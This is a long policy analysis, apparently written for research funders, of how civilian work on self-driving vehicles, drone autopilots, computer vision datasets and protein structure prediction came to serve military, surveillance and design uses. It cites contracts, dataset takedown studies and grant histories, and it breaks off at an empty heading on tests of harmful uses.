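Overland AI, a University of Washington spinout that specializes in off-road driving, won a $20 million Marine Corps production contract in June 2026 for "about a dozen" vehicles. That is roughly $1.7 million per vehicle if the contract covers nothing else. Its chief executive, Byron Boots, told reporters that no other ground autonomy company had been the lead contractor on a production deal with the US military, according to Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground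 vehicles*. *The First Robot Contract* (2026), an analysis Nexithon Technologies wrote for investors, reports that the contract had grown to $25 million by October.

Boots spent about a decade teaching machines to drive off-road, and DARPA has run a separate programme, RACER, on crossing rough country without maps. These efforts suggest that progress on city streets did not solve the army's main problem, which was driving through open country. The military got cheaper sensors, development tools and companies with experienced engineers from work on road driving, but other researchers still had to do much of the off-road work.

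Military sales of self-driving vehicles remain small. In August 2026 the Army hired American Rheinmetall, working with Forterra and the truck maker Harbinger Motors, to develop self-driving supply vehicles, according to FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment* (2026). Seapower Magazine's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026) reports that in November the robotics company Neya Systems won $5.9 million to deliver driverless fuel carriers for land and water. These contracts are for trials and first batches, although Congress had wanted a third of the fleet to be unmanned by 2015.

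### Ground robots without much autonomy

Ukraine has deployed far more ground robots by using simpler ones, mostly small machines that a person steers by remote control. The robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that about 95 per cent of ground robot tasks in one brigade involve moving supplies or evacuating people, and only 2 per cent are combat. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the seventh brought the soldier back alive. A commander can accept such losses when the robots are cheap and the alternative is to send more people along the same route.

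These missions are close to what DARPA described in 2004, replacing soldiers in supply convoys. Ukraine achieved part of that aim with remote control, so the slow progress of self-driving software can't fully explain why the United States did not. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, observes that many American machines are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv is buying. The US military never faced Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, and it had less reason to settle for simple robots that it would often lose.

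### From model aircraft to the front

Small drones moved mainly from civilian to military use. Mobile phone makers had driven down the price of motion sensors, batteries and cameras, and model aircraft builders used them. A four-rotor drone is unstable without constant corrections, so it needs an autopilot, a small computer that reads the sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second.

Hobbyists and students wrote much of the best autopilot software and released it as free, open-source code that anyone may read, use and change. ArduPilot grew out of an online community that Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, started in 2007. PX4 came from a student project that Lorenz Meier led at ETH Zurich at about the same time. Farmers, surveyors and film-makers adopted drones built on such software, while the Chinese company DJI sold ready-made camera drones that a beginner could fly within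 minutes.

Ukrainian volunteers began adapting civilian drones for their army in 2014, and by 2016 Islamic State was using shop-bought drones as weapons in Iraq. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides used DJI's camera drones to watch the battlefield. DJI suspended business in both countries that April, but resellers and volunteers kept supplying its drones.

Hobby racing pilots steer small, fast drones using goggles that show live video from the aircraft. These drones cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian workshops turned versions of them into one of the war's most common weapons. By 2025 both armies were flying thousands of drones a day, according to Buntz. Bidochko reports that larger drones now deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions.

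Open-source autopilots have also been used in war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones running ArduPilot struck bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, and Anderson said publicly that he recognised the software. Under their code of conduct, ArduPilot's developers will not knowingly help anyone weaponise it, but the licence lets people use the code without asking them. Meier, who wrote PX4, took a different view. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Auterion, a company he co-founded, to supply 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian drones.

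Those kits depend on another civilian product, the small, cheap computers used in robots and consumer gadgets. These computers can run models that detect objects in camera images, so a drone may be able to complete its flight after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Most drones in the war still need a pilot for most of the flight.

### Racing without a pilot

Military and civilian interests have also overlapped from the start in research on drones that race by themselves. In the mid-2010s, DARPA began a programme on small drones that could fly quickly through buildings and woods without GPS or a pilot. In 2019, the arms maker Lockheed Martin sponsored a contest for self-flying racing drones, and a team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won the $1 million prize.

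In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that its drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots, using only the camera, motion sensor and computer on board. Swift had practised in simulation by trial and error, and the team had corrected the simulation with measurements from real flights. In 2025 a drone from Delft beat human champions at an event in Abu Dhabi.

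An army could clearly use a drone that flies fast with a single camera and little computing power. But Swift had trained specifically for a track it knew in advance. The gates stayed in place, nobody jammed or shot at it, and it could not recover from a crash as a human pilot sometimes can. A battlefield is more like DARPA's buildings and woods than a racetrack. So far, the hobby has probably contributed more to the war through its cheap aircraft and trained pilots than through its best racing software.

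### What made the difference

| | Self-driving ground vehicles | Small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Mapped streets in civilian life, unmapped and dangerous ground in war | Mostly open air in both, with jamming added in war |
| Code | Mostly the property of companies | Good autopilots free to copy and change |
| Price | $650,000 to almost $3 million for the Army's combat vehicle | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars |
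| Wartime demand | Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, then years without a comparable emergency | A long war against a larger army |
| Ease of adaptation | New sensors, controls, command links and training | Small workshops can do much of the work |

Every row favours drones, so it is hard to tell from two cases which of the five factors mattered most. Ukraine's ground robots provide a little more evidence, because they serve in the same war and much of their technology is also cheap. They averaged about 240 supply and evacuation missions a day in January 2026 and about 810 in August. By then, thousands of aerial drones had been flying every day for at least a year. Ground robots therefore spread later and on a smaller scale, despite equally urgent demand. This suggests that operating conditions were a real obstacle, since drones can fly over the mud, craters and mines that stop ground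 robots.

The effects of price and demand also depend on each other. An army can try out a $500 drone, lose it and buy another the same afternoon. It can't replace a $3 million vehicle that easily, so each trial needs more planning and approval. Ukrainian soldiers needed to find out what worked in the war, and low prices meant they could run thousands of trials.

Whether code is open seems to affect who gets a technology more than whether any army gets it. Kodiak's software is private, but the Marine Corps was able to hire the company. A hostile government or an armed group would find that much harder. By contrast, both sides in Ukraine can download the same open-source autopilots. A funder worried mainly about terrorists or foreign armies therefore has more reason to care about openness than one worried about its own government's weapons.

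### Whether different funding would have changed the outcome

A foundation in 2007 that wanted the benefits of self-driving vehicles with as little military use as possible would probably have done better to fund city taxis than machines for forestry or rough farmland. Much of the work on taxis concerns traffic lights, lane markings and pedestrians, which hardly matter in open country. A forestry machine has to judge mud, slopes and undergrowth, much as an army vehicle does. The Army's disappointment in 2024 and Overland's contract in 2026 both fit this view.

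A funder's choice of civilian application would have made less difference to sensors and tools. Better and cheaper lidar helps autonomous taxis, tractors and missile carriers, so a foundation that paid for sensors would have supported all three, whatever the programme's stated purpose.

A single funder's influence would also have been small. Suppose, for illustration, that all the world's research on road driving brought autonomous military ground vehicles forward by five years, and that the foundation paid for 1 per cent of it. If every dollar had the same effect, the foundation's funding would have brought them forward by about 18 days. If 60 per cent of the work it funded would have happened anyway, the figure would fall to about a week. An early grant that brought many other people into the field, as DARPA's races may have done, could have a far larger effect.

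Funding a different civilian use would have made even less difference for small drones. A crop-monitoring drone, a delivery drone and a camera drone all need to stay level, hold a position and follow a route, and the same autopilot does all of this. Demand for phones and toys, which no research funder controlled, made most of the parts cheap. The two leading open-source autopilots appeared within a few years of each other, so losing either one would probably have caused only a short delay.

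Researchers could test these judgements more directly by training three versions of an off-road vehicle's software: one on city driving, one on farm work, and one on neither. They would run each version over the same unfamiliar ground and count how often a person had to take over. If the city version did no better than the one without civilian training, that would be good evidence that training on city driving does little to help a military vehicle. The test would not measure any benefit to military projects from cheaper sensors and experienced staff.

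Economists could study the movement of people by comparing the 11 teams that reached the final of the Urban Challenge with the 24 semi-finalists that did not. Employment records and patents would show how many members of each group later worked on robotaxis or weapons. The most useful comparison is between teams just above and just below the cut, as in the studies of medical grants near the funding line. With so few teams, only a large difference would be detectable.

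Drones offer a better natural experiment, because China restricted exports of some drones and parts in 2023. Researchers could compare the prices and delivery times of particular parts before and after the restrictions, and check whether Ukrainian and Russian workshops built fewer drones or switched suppliers. They could also trace a feature funded by a civilian grant through the public code histories of the open-source autopilots, which record and date each change. If the feature turned up in captured military drones within months, a funder could not count on a long delay before military use.

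## How computer vision datasets and benchmarks reached military and surveillance use

A drone that loses its radio link can use its camera to finish its flight, but only if its computer recognises what the camera sees. Researchers first got computers to recognise images well by training them on photographs from the web, mostly of animals, vehicles and household objects. They shared the photographs, the trained models and the scores they used to rank the results, and armies and police suppliers could download most of this material without asking permission.

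### How a score focuses a field

A labelled dataset pairs each picture with the answer a program should give. ImageNet, which a university team released in 2009, eventually held about 14 million web photographs sorted into categories by what they show. From 2010 the team ran an annual contest on 1,000 of the categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog. In 2012 researchers from the University of Toronto won with a deep neural network. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly all the leading entrants used the same approach.

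COCO, a dataset that Microsoft and several universities released in 2014, set programs the harder task of locating each object in an image as well as naming it. Workers outlined objects of 80 common kinds, including people, cars and trucks, in images of everyday scenes.

A research group that enters such a contest gets free data and a result that reviewers can quickly compare with others, while a group that works on its own problem has to collect pictures and then persuade reviewers that the problem matters.

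A benchmark can also bring a technology to market. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, tests whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best score rose from 84.5 per cent in 2010 to 99.9 per cent by the time it was written. Commercial systems produced three of the 38 results added to the benchmark's website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, the website gained a disclaimer against using the scores to show that a product was fit for sale.

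### From street photographs to satellite images

Few aid agencies or armies have a million labelled pictures of their own, but they can start from a model someone else has trained. A neural network processes a picture in layers. The early layers pick out edges and textures, the middle layers combine these into parts such as wheels, and the last layer turns the parts into a score for each category. ResNet-50, a widely used design, has about 25 million adjustable values, or parameters.

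To retrain the network for a new task, an engineer replaces the last layer. The earlier layers reduce each picture to 2,048 numbers, so a new last layer with five categories has 2,048 × 5 + 5 = 10,245 parameters. If the engineer keeps the earlier layers fixed, training has to set only about 10,000 values instead of 25 million, and a few hundred pictures may be enough. Engineers often let the earlier layers change slightly as well, which they call fine-tuning.

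An aid agency that wants to find trucks stranded by a flood might begin with a detector trained on COCO, where most trucks appear from the side and may be hundreds of pixels long. From above, a truck looks like a plain rectangle, and in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a nine-metre truck is only 30 pixels long. It still has the edges and corners that the detector's early layers pick up, but its wheels aren't visible, so the later layers have to be retrained on new examples.

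The agency could get those from xView, a public dataset. It has 1,127 satellite images at that resolution and about a million labelled objects, including some 280,000 vehicles, according to *cofga* (2021), a paper on a similar dataset. A final round of training on a few hundred local pictures would adapt the model to the region's roads and roofs. An army looking for military trucks could follow the same steps but would need its own labelled pictures for the final round.

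*xView* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, presents this kind of reuse as a goal. It notes that the next hurricane or earthquake will probably strike somewhere without labelled images, and that methods able to learn from few examples could help relief workers adapt quickly. An army sent to an unfamiliar country would also need to adapt quickly with few labelled images.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, now the Defense Innovation Unit, built the xView dataset with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US military and intelligence services. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) says the aim was to find new solutions for both national security and disaster response, so xView was not really a relief project that the military later took over. Its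 60 object categories include buildings and storage tanks as well as cargo planes and ships. Researchers still use the dataset. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested recent detectors on it and notes that its rarest category has fewer than 1,000 examples, while the most common have hundreds of thousands. Anyone who wants to detect a rare kind of vehicle would therefore still need to label more images.

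### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project's first task was to detect 38 kinds of objects in that video. Google helped with TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, which any laboratory could download for free. The military had to supply the video and pay people to label it, because a model could not learn what a particular vehicle looks like from a drone by training on photographs of dogs and buses.

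Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. The project continued with other suppliers. In May 2024 the data-analysis company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five military commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. Besides interpreting video, the system now combines many sources of data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets.

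The Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract above $1 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year. That status usually brings a regular place in the budget. A further memo directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*).

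The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. He was promoting the system at a conference, and the figure does not show how many targets the vision models found or how many US forces would have struck without the models.

Maven benefited from civilian vision research, but nobody has shown by how much. ImageNet and free software probably saved its engineers years of basic work, but they could not get labelled military video from civilian researchers. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, told the same conference that secure computing is now one of the department's biggest shortages, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. A civilian grant for better detectors would do little to relieve either shortage.

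### One researcher's refusal

Joseph Redmon was the lead author of the 2016 paper on YOLO (You Only Look Once), an object detector. YOLO finds all the objects in a picture in one pass, while earlier detectors typically examined many parts of it separately. This makes YOLO fast enough for live video, and Redmon released the code for anyone to use.

In the 2018 paper on the third version of YOLO, Redmon asked what people would do with such detectors and observed that "the other people heavily funding vision research are the military", a passage quoted by Clark (2018) in *ImportAI 88*. In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing vision research. He was responding to a discussion that began with a new rule requiring authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to describe the wider effects of their work, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research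 Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Redmon wrote that he had loved the work but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore", according to *Code No Evil*.

Three other developers published a fourth version of YOLO that April. If the refusal was meant to slow the technology, it did so by at most a few months, and perhaps not at all, since the three may have been at work already. The code was public, and any newcomer could use the COCO benchmark to see which changes were improvements. The protest at Google had a similar result on a larger scale, because the Pentagon could hire someone else.

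Both cases involve popular methods that many people are able to work on, so they cannot show what refusal achieves in a small field. A specialist whom only two or three people could replace might cause a real delay by refusing. Redmon's example may also have influenced colleagues who never announced their decisions, and no one has counted them.

Redmon eventually returned to computer vision, but for a different application. He now works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle on OlmoEarth, a family of models that interpret satellite images for environmental and humanitarian groups. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at a workshop on AI for peace, Redmon (2026) summarised much of his thinking since leaving AI research. His withdrawal probably helped the field he joined more than it hindered the one he left.

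### Faces from the web and from a campus

Face recognition had security sponsors long before it had many commercial customers. In 1993 a counterdrug programme in the US Defense Department began paying for FERET, a collection of face photographs and a series of tests. The stated aim was to help security, intelligence and police staff. Researchers photographed about 1,200 people, gave laboratories some of the pictures and kept others for testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has run successor tests since 2000, with entries from companies around the world. Much of the later surveillance use was therefore what the original funder wanted.

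Later datasets were much larger and easier to get. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million web photographs of roughly 100,000 people, for a contest in identifying people by their faces.

Eight cameras on Duke University's campus each recorded 85 minutes of video for the DukeMTMC dataset on one day in March 2014, capturing about 2,000 people walking between classes. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Facial Recognition Software Developed at Duke Linked to Chinese Surveillance Programs*. The task was to follow a person from one camera to the next, which police also want to do with networks of street cameras.

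In 2018 alone, more than 90 research projects in China acknowledged using the Duke data, according to *Duke MTMC*, a page from a project that traces such datasets. They included work by the surveillance and face-recognition companies Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime, and by two Chinese military universities. *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), in the student newspaper the Duke Chronicle, also reported the military researchers' tests. An American military funder had paid for the dataset, which a rival army's researchers then downloaded. The published papers show that these researchers tested software on the data, but not that the software went into service.

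### What withdrawal achieved

In April 2019, after critics had documented these uses, the creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC took both datasets offline. Peng and colleagues then collected papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, LFW or anything derived from them, and read 946 of those papers to see which had used the data. They also searched for surviving copies of the datasets.

| Found by 2021 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
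|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on the data | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a sample of about a fifth | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is representative, roughly 275 papers used the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M data and 370 used the DukeMTMC data in the year after the takedown. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, had earlier reported at least 135 such papers for the Duke data, many at leading conferences. These figures exclude use by companies and police forces that publish nothing.

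Besides copies, another reason is that many researchers used a more convenient version of the data and never handled the original files. The most popular form of the Duke data was a set of cropped pictures for "re-identification", or recognising the same person on another camera. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the original labels, with far less work than filming and labelling a new crowd. The abstract of another version, *DukeMTMC4ReID*, attributes the growth of re-identification research to its "broad use in security and surveillance applications." Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 of them enabled a new application that raised ethical concerns. One of these added masks to the faces in LFW so that programs could learn to recognise people wearing masks.

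The creators also did not make clear to users why they had removed the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of the Duke researchers apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not in an official notice. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) observes that datasets in general often remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers, after their creators have withdrawn them.

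Licences did little to keep datasets out of military and surveillance use. MS-Celeb-1M permitted only non-commercial research, yet of 21 repositories with models trained on it, 18 released them under licences that allow commercial use. ImageNet's terms have a similar restriction, but the main free software packages for AI include models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found online discussions in which developers assumed that a licence on pictures does not cover a model trained on them. They call this evidence anecdotal, but the assumption is understandable, since an engineer can download the model without ever handling the pictures. The Duke dataset's terms prohibited commercial purposes, but on an ordinary reading that does not rule out military use.

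A funder could write better terms for dataset use. Peng and colleagues suggest stating whether restrictions apply to trained models, requiring permission for derived datasets, and deciding requests for risky data case by case. They also want datasets to have permanent identifiers, because use is hard to trace without them and none of the 38 datasets they checked had one. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan applies the findings to a proposed public service that would supply American academics with data and computing power. These measures take staff time and work best if they are in place before a dataset is released. Reviewing each request would probably have kept the Duke data from openly military applicants, but it would have been less effective against a civilian university that passed on a copy.

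### When police data helped sell software to shops

The best measurement of how much one use of vision software helps another comes from China's face-recognition industry, although in that case surveillance work helped commercial work. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether companies that gained access to police video went on to release more software for commercial customers.

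They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. About 1,100 of the companies had won at least one. To measure output, they counted new products and major upgrades, which Chinese companies have to register with a ministry, and trained a program to sort them by intended customer.

A police contract also brings money, reputation and political contacts, so comparing companies that won contracts with companies that didn't could not isolate the effect of data. Beraja and colleagues instead compared companies whose first public security contracts came from places with many surveillance cameras per resident to companies whose first contracts came from places with few. Both groups had the benefits of a government customer, but the first got much more video.

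| Extra products over three years, camera-rich against camera-poor contracts | Estimate | Approximate 95% range | Increase on output before the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1.9 | 0.8 to 2.9 | 20% |
| Government | 2.9 | 1.7 to 4.2 | 52% |

After allowing for lasting differences between companies, the study found that the two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before the contracts. The companies with more video were older and better funded, but adjusting for this made little difference. The sorting program is a weaker point because it identified the intended customer correctly only 72 per cent of the time in tests, so some "commercial" products may have been for the state. The result still held when the researchers kept only the products the program had classified with more confidence.

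Companies' output for the police and their commercial output rose together, even though police work could have taken engineers away from commercial products. In *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang told Harvard Magazine that companies do not have to choose between the two because "the same algorithm can be applied in multiple places at the same time." For example, a program that matches faces across street cameras can also follow a shopper around a store. The companies also seem to have learned to manage large amounts of data, since they released more storage and transmission software, but this did not explain away the effect on commercial products.

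Dividing 1.9 by 2.9 gives about 0.65 extra commercial products for each extra government product. This ratio is a poor substitute for σ, because products vary in importance and because police data caused both increases. The transfer also took place within companies, where licences and secrecy rules may not have restricted it. Still, if a model trained on police video is useful in shops, a model trained on video of shoppers is probably useful to the police. The study did not test transfer from commercial to government use, which is what a civilian funder would worry about.

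The police also paid for the work and supplied the data. A company with the same algorithm and a civilian grant, but no such customer, might not spend months turning it into a surveillance product. Maven also had a customer willing to pay for labels and to keep paying for nearly a decade.

### Whether harmless pictures would have been safer

The choice of domain clearly mattered for the examples and labels themselves. The Duke data was useful to Hikvision because it showed people passing several cameras, with labels identifying each person, and collecting new data of this kind would have taken time and money. If a funder in 2014 had paid for pictures of wheat leaves or chest X-rays instead of students, nobody could have used them to test whether a program can follow a person across a campus.

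Image models can be retrained to analyse subjects that were rare in their original training pictures. Only three of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest were kinds of people, such as scuba divers, though people also appeared in the background of some photographs in other categories. Models trained on ImageNet still became a standard starting point for software that analyses people. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts that after an audit by other researchers found offensive labels in ImageNet and another dataset, Tiny Images, ImageNet's curators blurred the faces in its pictures and another team built PASS, a dataset with no people in it. PASS's creators found that models first trained on it did about as well as those first trained on ImageNet, even at estimating people's posture. Leaving people out of a dataset protects the privacy of those who would have been pictured, but someone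 can still retrain the model to watch others.

New methods spread even more easily. In 2015 three researchers in Freiburg published U-Net, a network design for outlining cells in microscope images, which could learn from about 30 labelled pictures. Other researchers soon used it to outline buildings and roads in satellite images. Outlining cells is a harmless application for a funder to choose, but the design appealed to people in other fields because they, like biologists, had few labelled examples. This fits the finding by Kalluri and colleagues that surveillance patents cite even vision research with no obvious connection to people.

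Face and leaf datasets differ in more than what they show. Face datasets were also free to download, and police forces and phone makers wanted the results. Leaf datasets lack most of those customers, so some of the contrast between the two may come from demand. Peng and colleagues studied only datasets of people, and there are no comparable figures for medicine or farming.

OlmoEarth is a more detailed example from a harmless domain, because its makers have described how they built it. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (*OlmoEarth*, 2025) trained the models to predict hidden parts of data from 285,288 places around the world, each observed repeatedly over a year. Users then fine-tune a model for a job such as mapping crops or mangroves, using what an Ai2 researcher called "a relatively small amount of expert data" (Geo Week News, 2025). When the team fine-tuned its models and up to 12 others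 on 29 tasks, OlmoEarth was best on 19.

The images have a resolution of ten metres per pixel. A car is less than half a pixel long at that scale, so the model could not pick out a tank, whatever examples an army trained it on. Adding sharper images, at 2.5 metres per pixel, brought no significant improvement on the team's tests, so a funder could insist on coarse images for that kind of work and lose very little. Large objects would still be visible. A 200-metre ship is 20 pixels long, and Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) lists vessel detection among the uses, for maritime safety and catching illegal fishing, though a navy could want it too.

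Drone photographs of farm fields may have a resolution of one centimetre per pixel, which makes a car 450 pixels long. A model trained on them would be a much better starting point for a military detector than one trained on coarser images of crops, although both projects would count as crop monitoring. A funder choosing between the two should therefore consider the sensor and the resolution as well as the crop.

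According to Voxel51, a company that sells software for managing image data, anyone can download OlmoEarth's trained models, but the licence bars military and extractive-industry use. Given what happened to ImageNet's terms, the licence is unlikely to stop a foreign navy. It may still deter a defence contractor that has lawyers and an auditable supply chain, and unlike the Duke licence, it explicitly prohibits the use its authors want to prevent.

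## How protein structure prediction led to design tools with dangerous uses

Research on proteins developed much as computer vision did. A free public dataset and a regular contest drew researchers to one problem, and the models that solved it became the basis for other tools. Causing harm with a model takes longer in biology, however, because somebody has to make the protein described in a computer file before it can hurt anyone, whereas an army can load a vision model onto a drone in minutes.

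### A public archive and a blind test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body, from carrying oxygen to recognising a virus. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment is much harder and has often taken months or years.

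In the 1960s, scientists who had solved a protein structure shared it by mailing punched cards or magnetic tapes to colleagues. In June 1971 Walter Hamilton offered to set up a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory, according to *The data universe of structural biology*. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) began that year with seven structures. Researchers already expected that a collection of known structures would help them predict unknown ones. Contributing was voluntary at first, so Tom Koetzle, who took over after Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to colleagues to encourage them to send their data. Journals and funding agencies later made depositing data a condition of publication. *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* reports that by 2024 the archive held more than 227,000 structures, all free to download.

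The archive gave researchers examples to learn from, but they also needed a fair way to compare their methods. Since 1994 they have held a contest every two years called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Since the teams have not seen the answers, they can't adjust their programs to fit them, as researchers could with Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the answers were public.

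The main CASP score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and work out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their real positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent of its amino acids within those distances would score about 84.

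For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed around 40 or below for a decade. In 2018 AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, raised it to nearly 60. A redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020 and about 92 across the whole contest, which is close to the accuracy of many experiments.

AlphaFold starts by comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines many such clues with patterns from known structures, then predicts each atom's position and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The public database of AlphaFold's predictions grew from about 300,000 structures in 2021 to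 over 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an open archive. David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design and structure prediction. Liang and Zardecki (2025) write in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that this work "depended critically" on open access to the archive. They both work for the PDB, but the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) likewise calls the archive the foundation for AlphaFold. A rough cost estimate also supports them. At about $100,000 per structure, a commonly quoted figure, repeating the experiments behind the whole archive would cost about $23 billion, more than any AI company would have paid to enter a structure prediction contest.

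### From predicting shapes to designing proteins

A structure prediction program takes a known protein sequence and works out how it folds. A design program does the reverse, looking for a sequence that will produce a chosen shape or function. A prediction can usually be checked against a single experimental answer, but a design problem may have a vast number of acceptable answers or none. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, roughly a 1 followed by 130 zeros. Most would not fold into anything useful, but many quite different sequences can fold into nearly the same shape.

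People designed proteins before AlphaFold. Baker's group at the University of Washington developed Rosetta, a program based on the physics and chemistry of molecules, and used it in 2003 to make a protein with a shape unknown in nature. But the method was slow, and many designs failed in the laboratory.

After AlphaFold's success at the CASP contest in 2020, Baker's group used ideas that DeepMind had presented there to build its own predictor, RoseTTAFold. The group published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. The contest had therefore helped a competitor get close to DeepMind's best system within eight months. In a field with a good public benchmark, funders should not expect a long delay before others can copy a result.

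The group then turned its predictor into a design tool. In 2023 it published RFdiffusion, a version of RoseTTAFold trained further to gradually turn a random arrangement of points into a plausible protein shape. A second program, ProteinMPNN, generates sequences that should fold into a given shape. Engineers reused networks in the same way when they adapted one trained on photographs of dogs to analyze satellite images. For proteins, going from good prediction to good design took about two years.

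Most uses of protein design tools are harmless or valuable. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, mentions enzymes that remove stains in laundry detergent and new antidotes to snake venom. Baker's institute also helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine, which South Korea approved in June 2022, a little over two years after the work began. That was very fast for a vaccine, but software spreads faster.

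### Who paid, and for what

Different funders paid for each stage, and most had no particular application in mind.

| Stage | Main source of money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | US government since 1971, with partners in Europe and Asia | An open archive for the whole of biology |
| CASP | NIH | A fair comparison of prediction methods |
| AlphaFold | Google | A solution to the prediction problem |
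| Rosetta and its successors | Public grants, charities and private donors | Vaccines, drugs and better design software |

A table in *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* lists the cost of running the US part of the archive as about $5 million a year and DeepMind's total expenses as £595 million. AlphaFold accounted for only a fraction of DeepMind's spending, and the archive's budget leaves out the experiments. Even so, the comparison suggests how much influence a dataset can have. The US government spent a small sum each year to maintain the resource that made protein folding worthwhile for a rich company to work on.

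The clearest attempt to fund a chosen application came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended $11,367,500 over five years for the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which Baker directs, and described the grant as support for a universal flu vaccine. The plan was to use designed proteins to build tiny particles that display the parts of the flu virus that vary least between strains. The body might then make antibodies that work against many strains.

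But about $5.6 million of the grant, nearly half, was for basic protein research and machine learning to improve Rosetta, according to a Science Philanthropy Alliance summary. The institute shared Rosetta with more than 150 developers at 23 universities and laboratories. Open Philanthropy stated this second aim publicly. It hoped that better software would let scientists design vaccines and antiviral drugs within weeks of getting a new virus's genetic sequence, and it expected the experiments to supply useful data for deep learning. Open Philanthropy did not discuss misuse in its published case for the grant.

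Two later grants followed the same division. One, for $3,263,750, supported Baker's design research in general, and the other, for $3,230,394 in 2021, supported the vaccine. The vaccine work made progress, and Good Ventures' *University of Washington — Universal Influenza Vaccines (Neil King)* describes a candidate that outperformed commercial flu vaccines in animal tests.

A funder who classified the first grant by its title would count all of it as vaccine research, but the software half was closer to capability research for all of protein design and probably had a much higher transfer rate, σ. The software work may also have made less difference, because DeepMind was working on the same problem with far more money. The institute had several other funders too, so nobody can say how much sooner its design tools arrived because of these grants.

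### Tests of harmful uses

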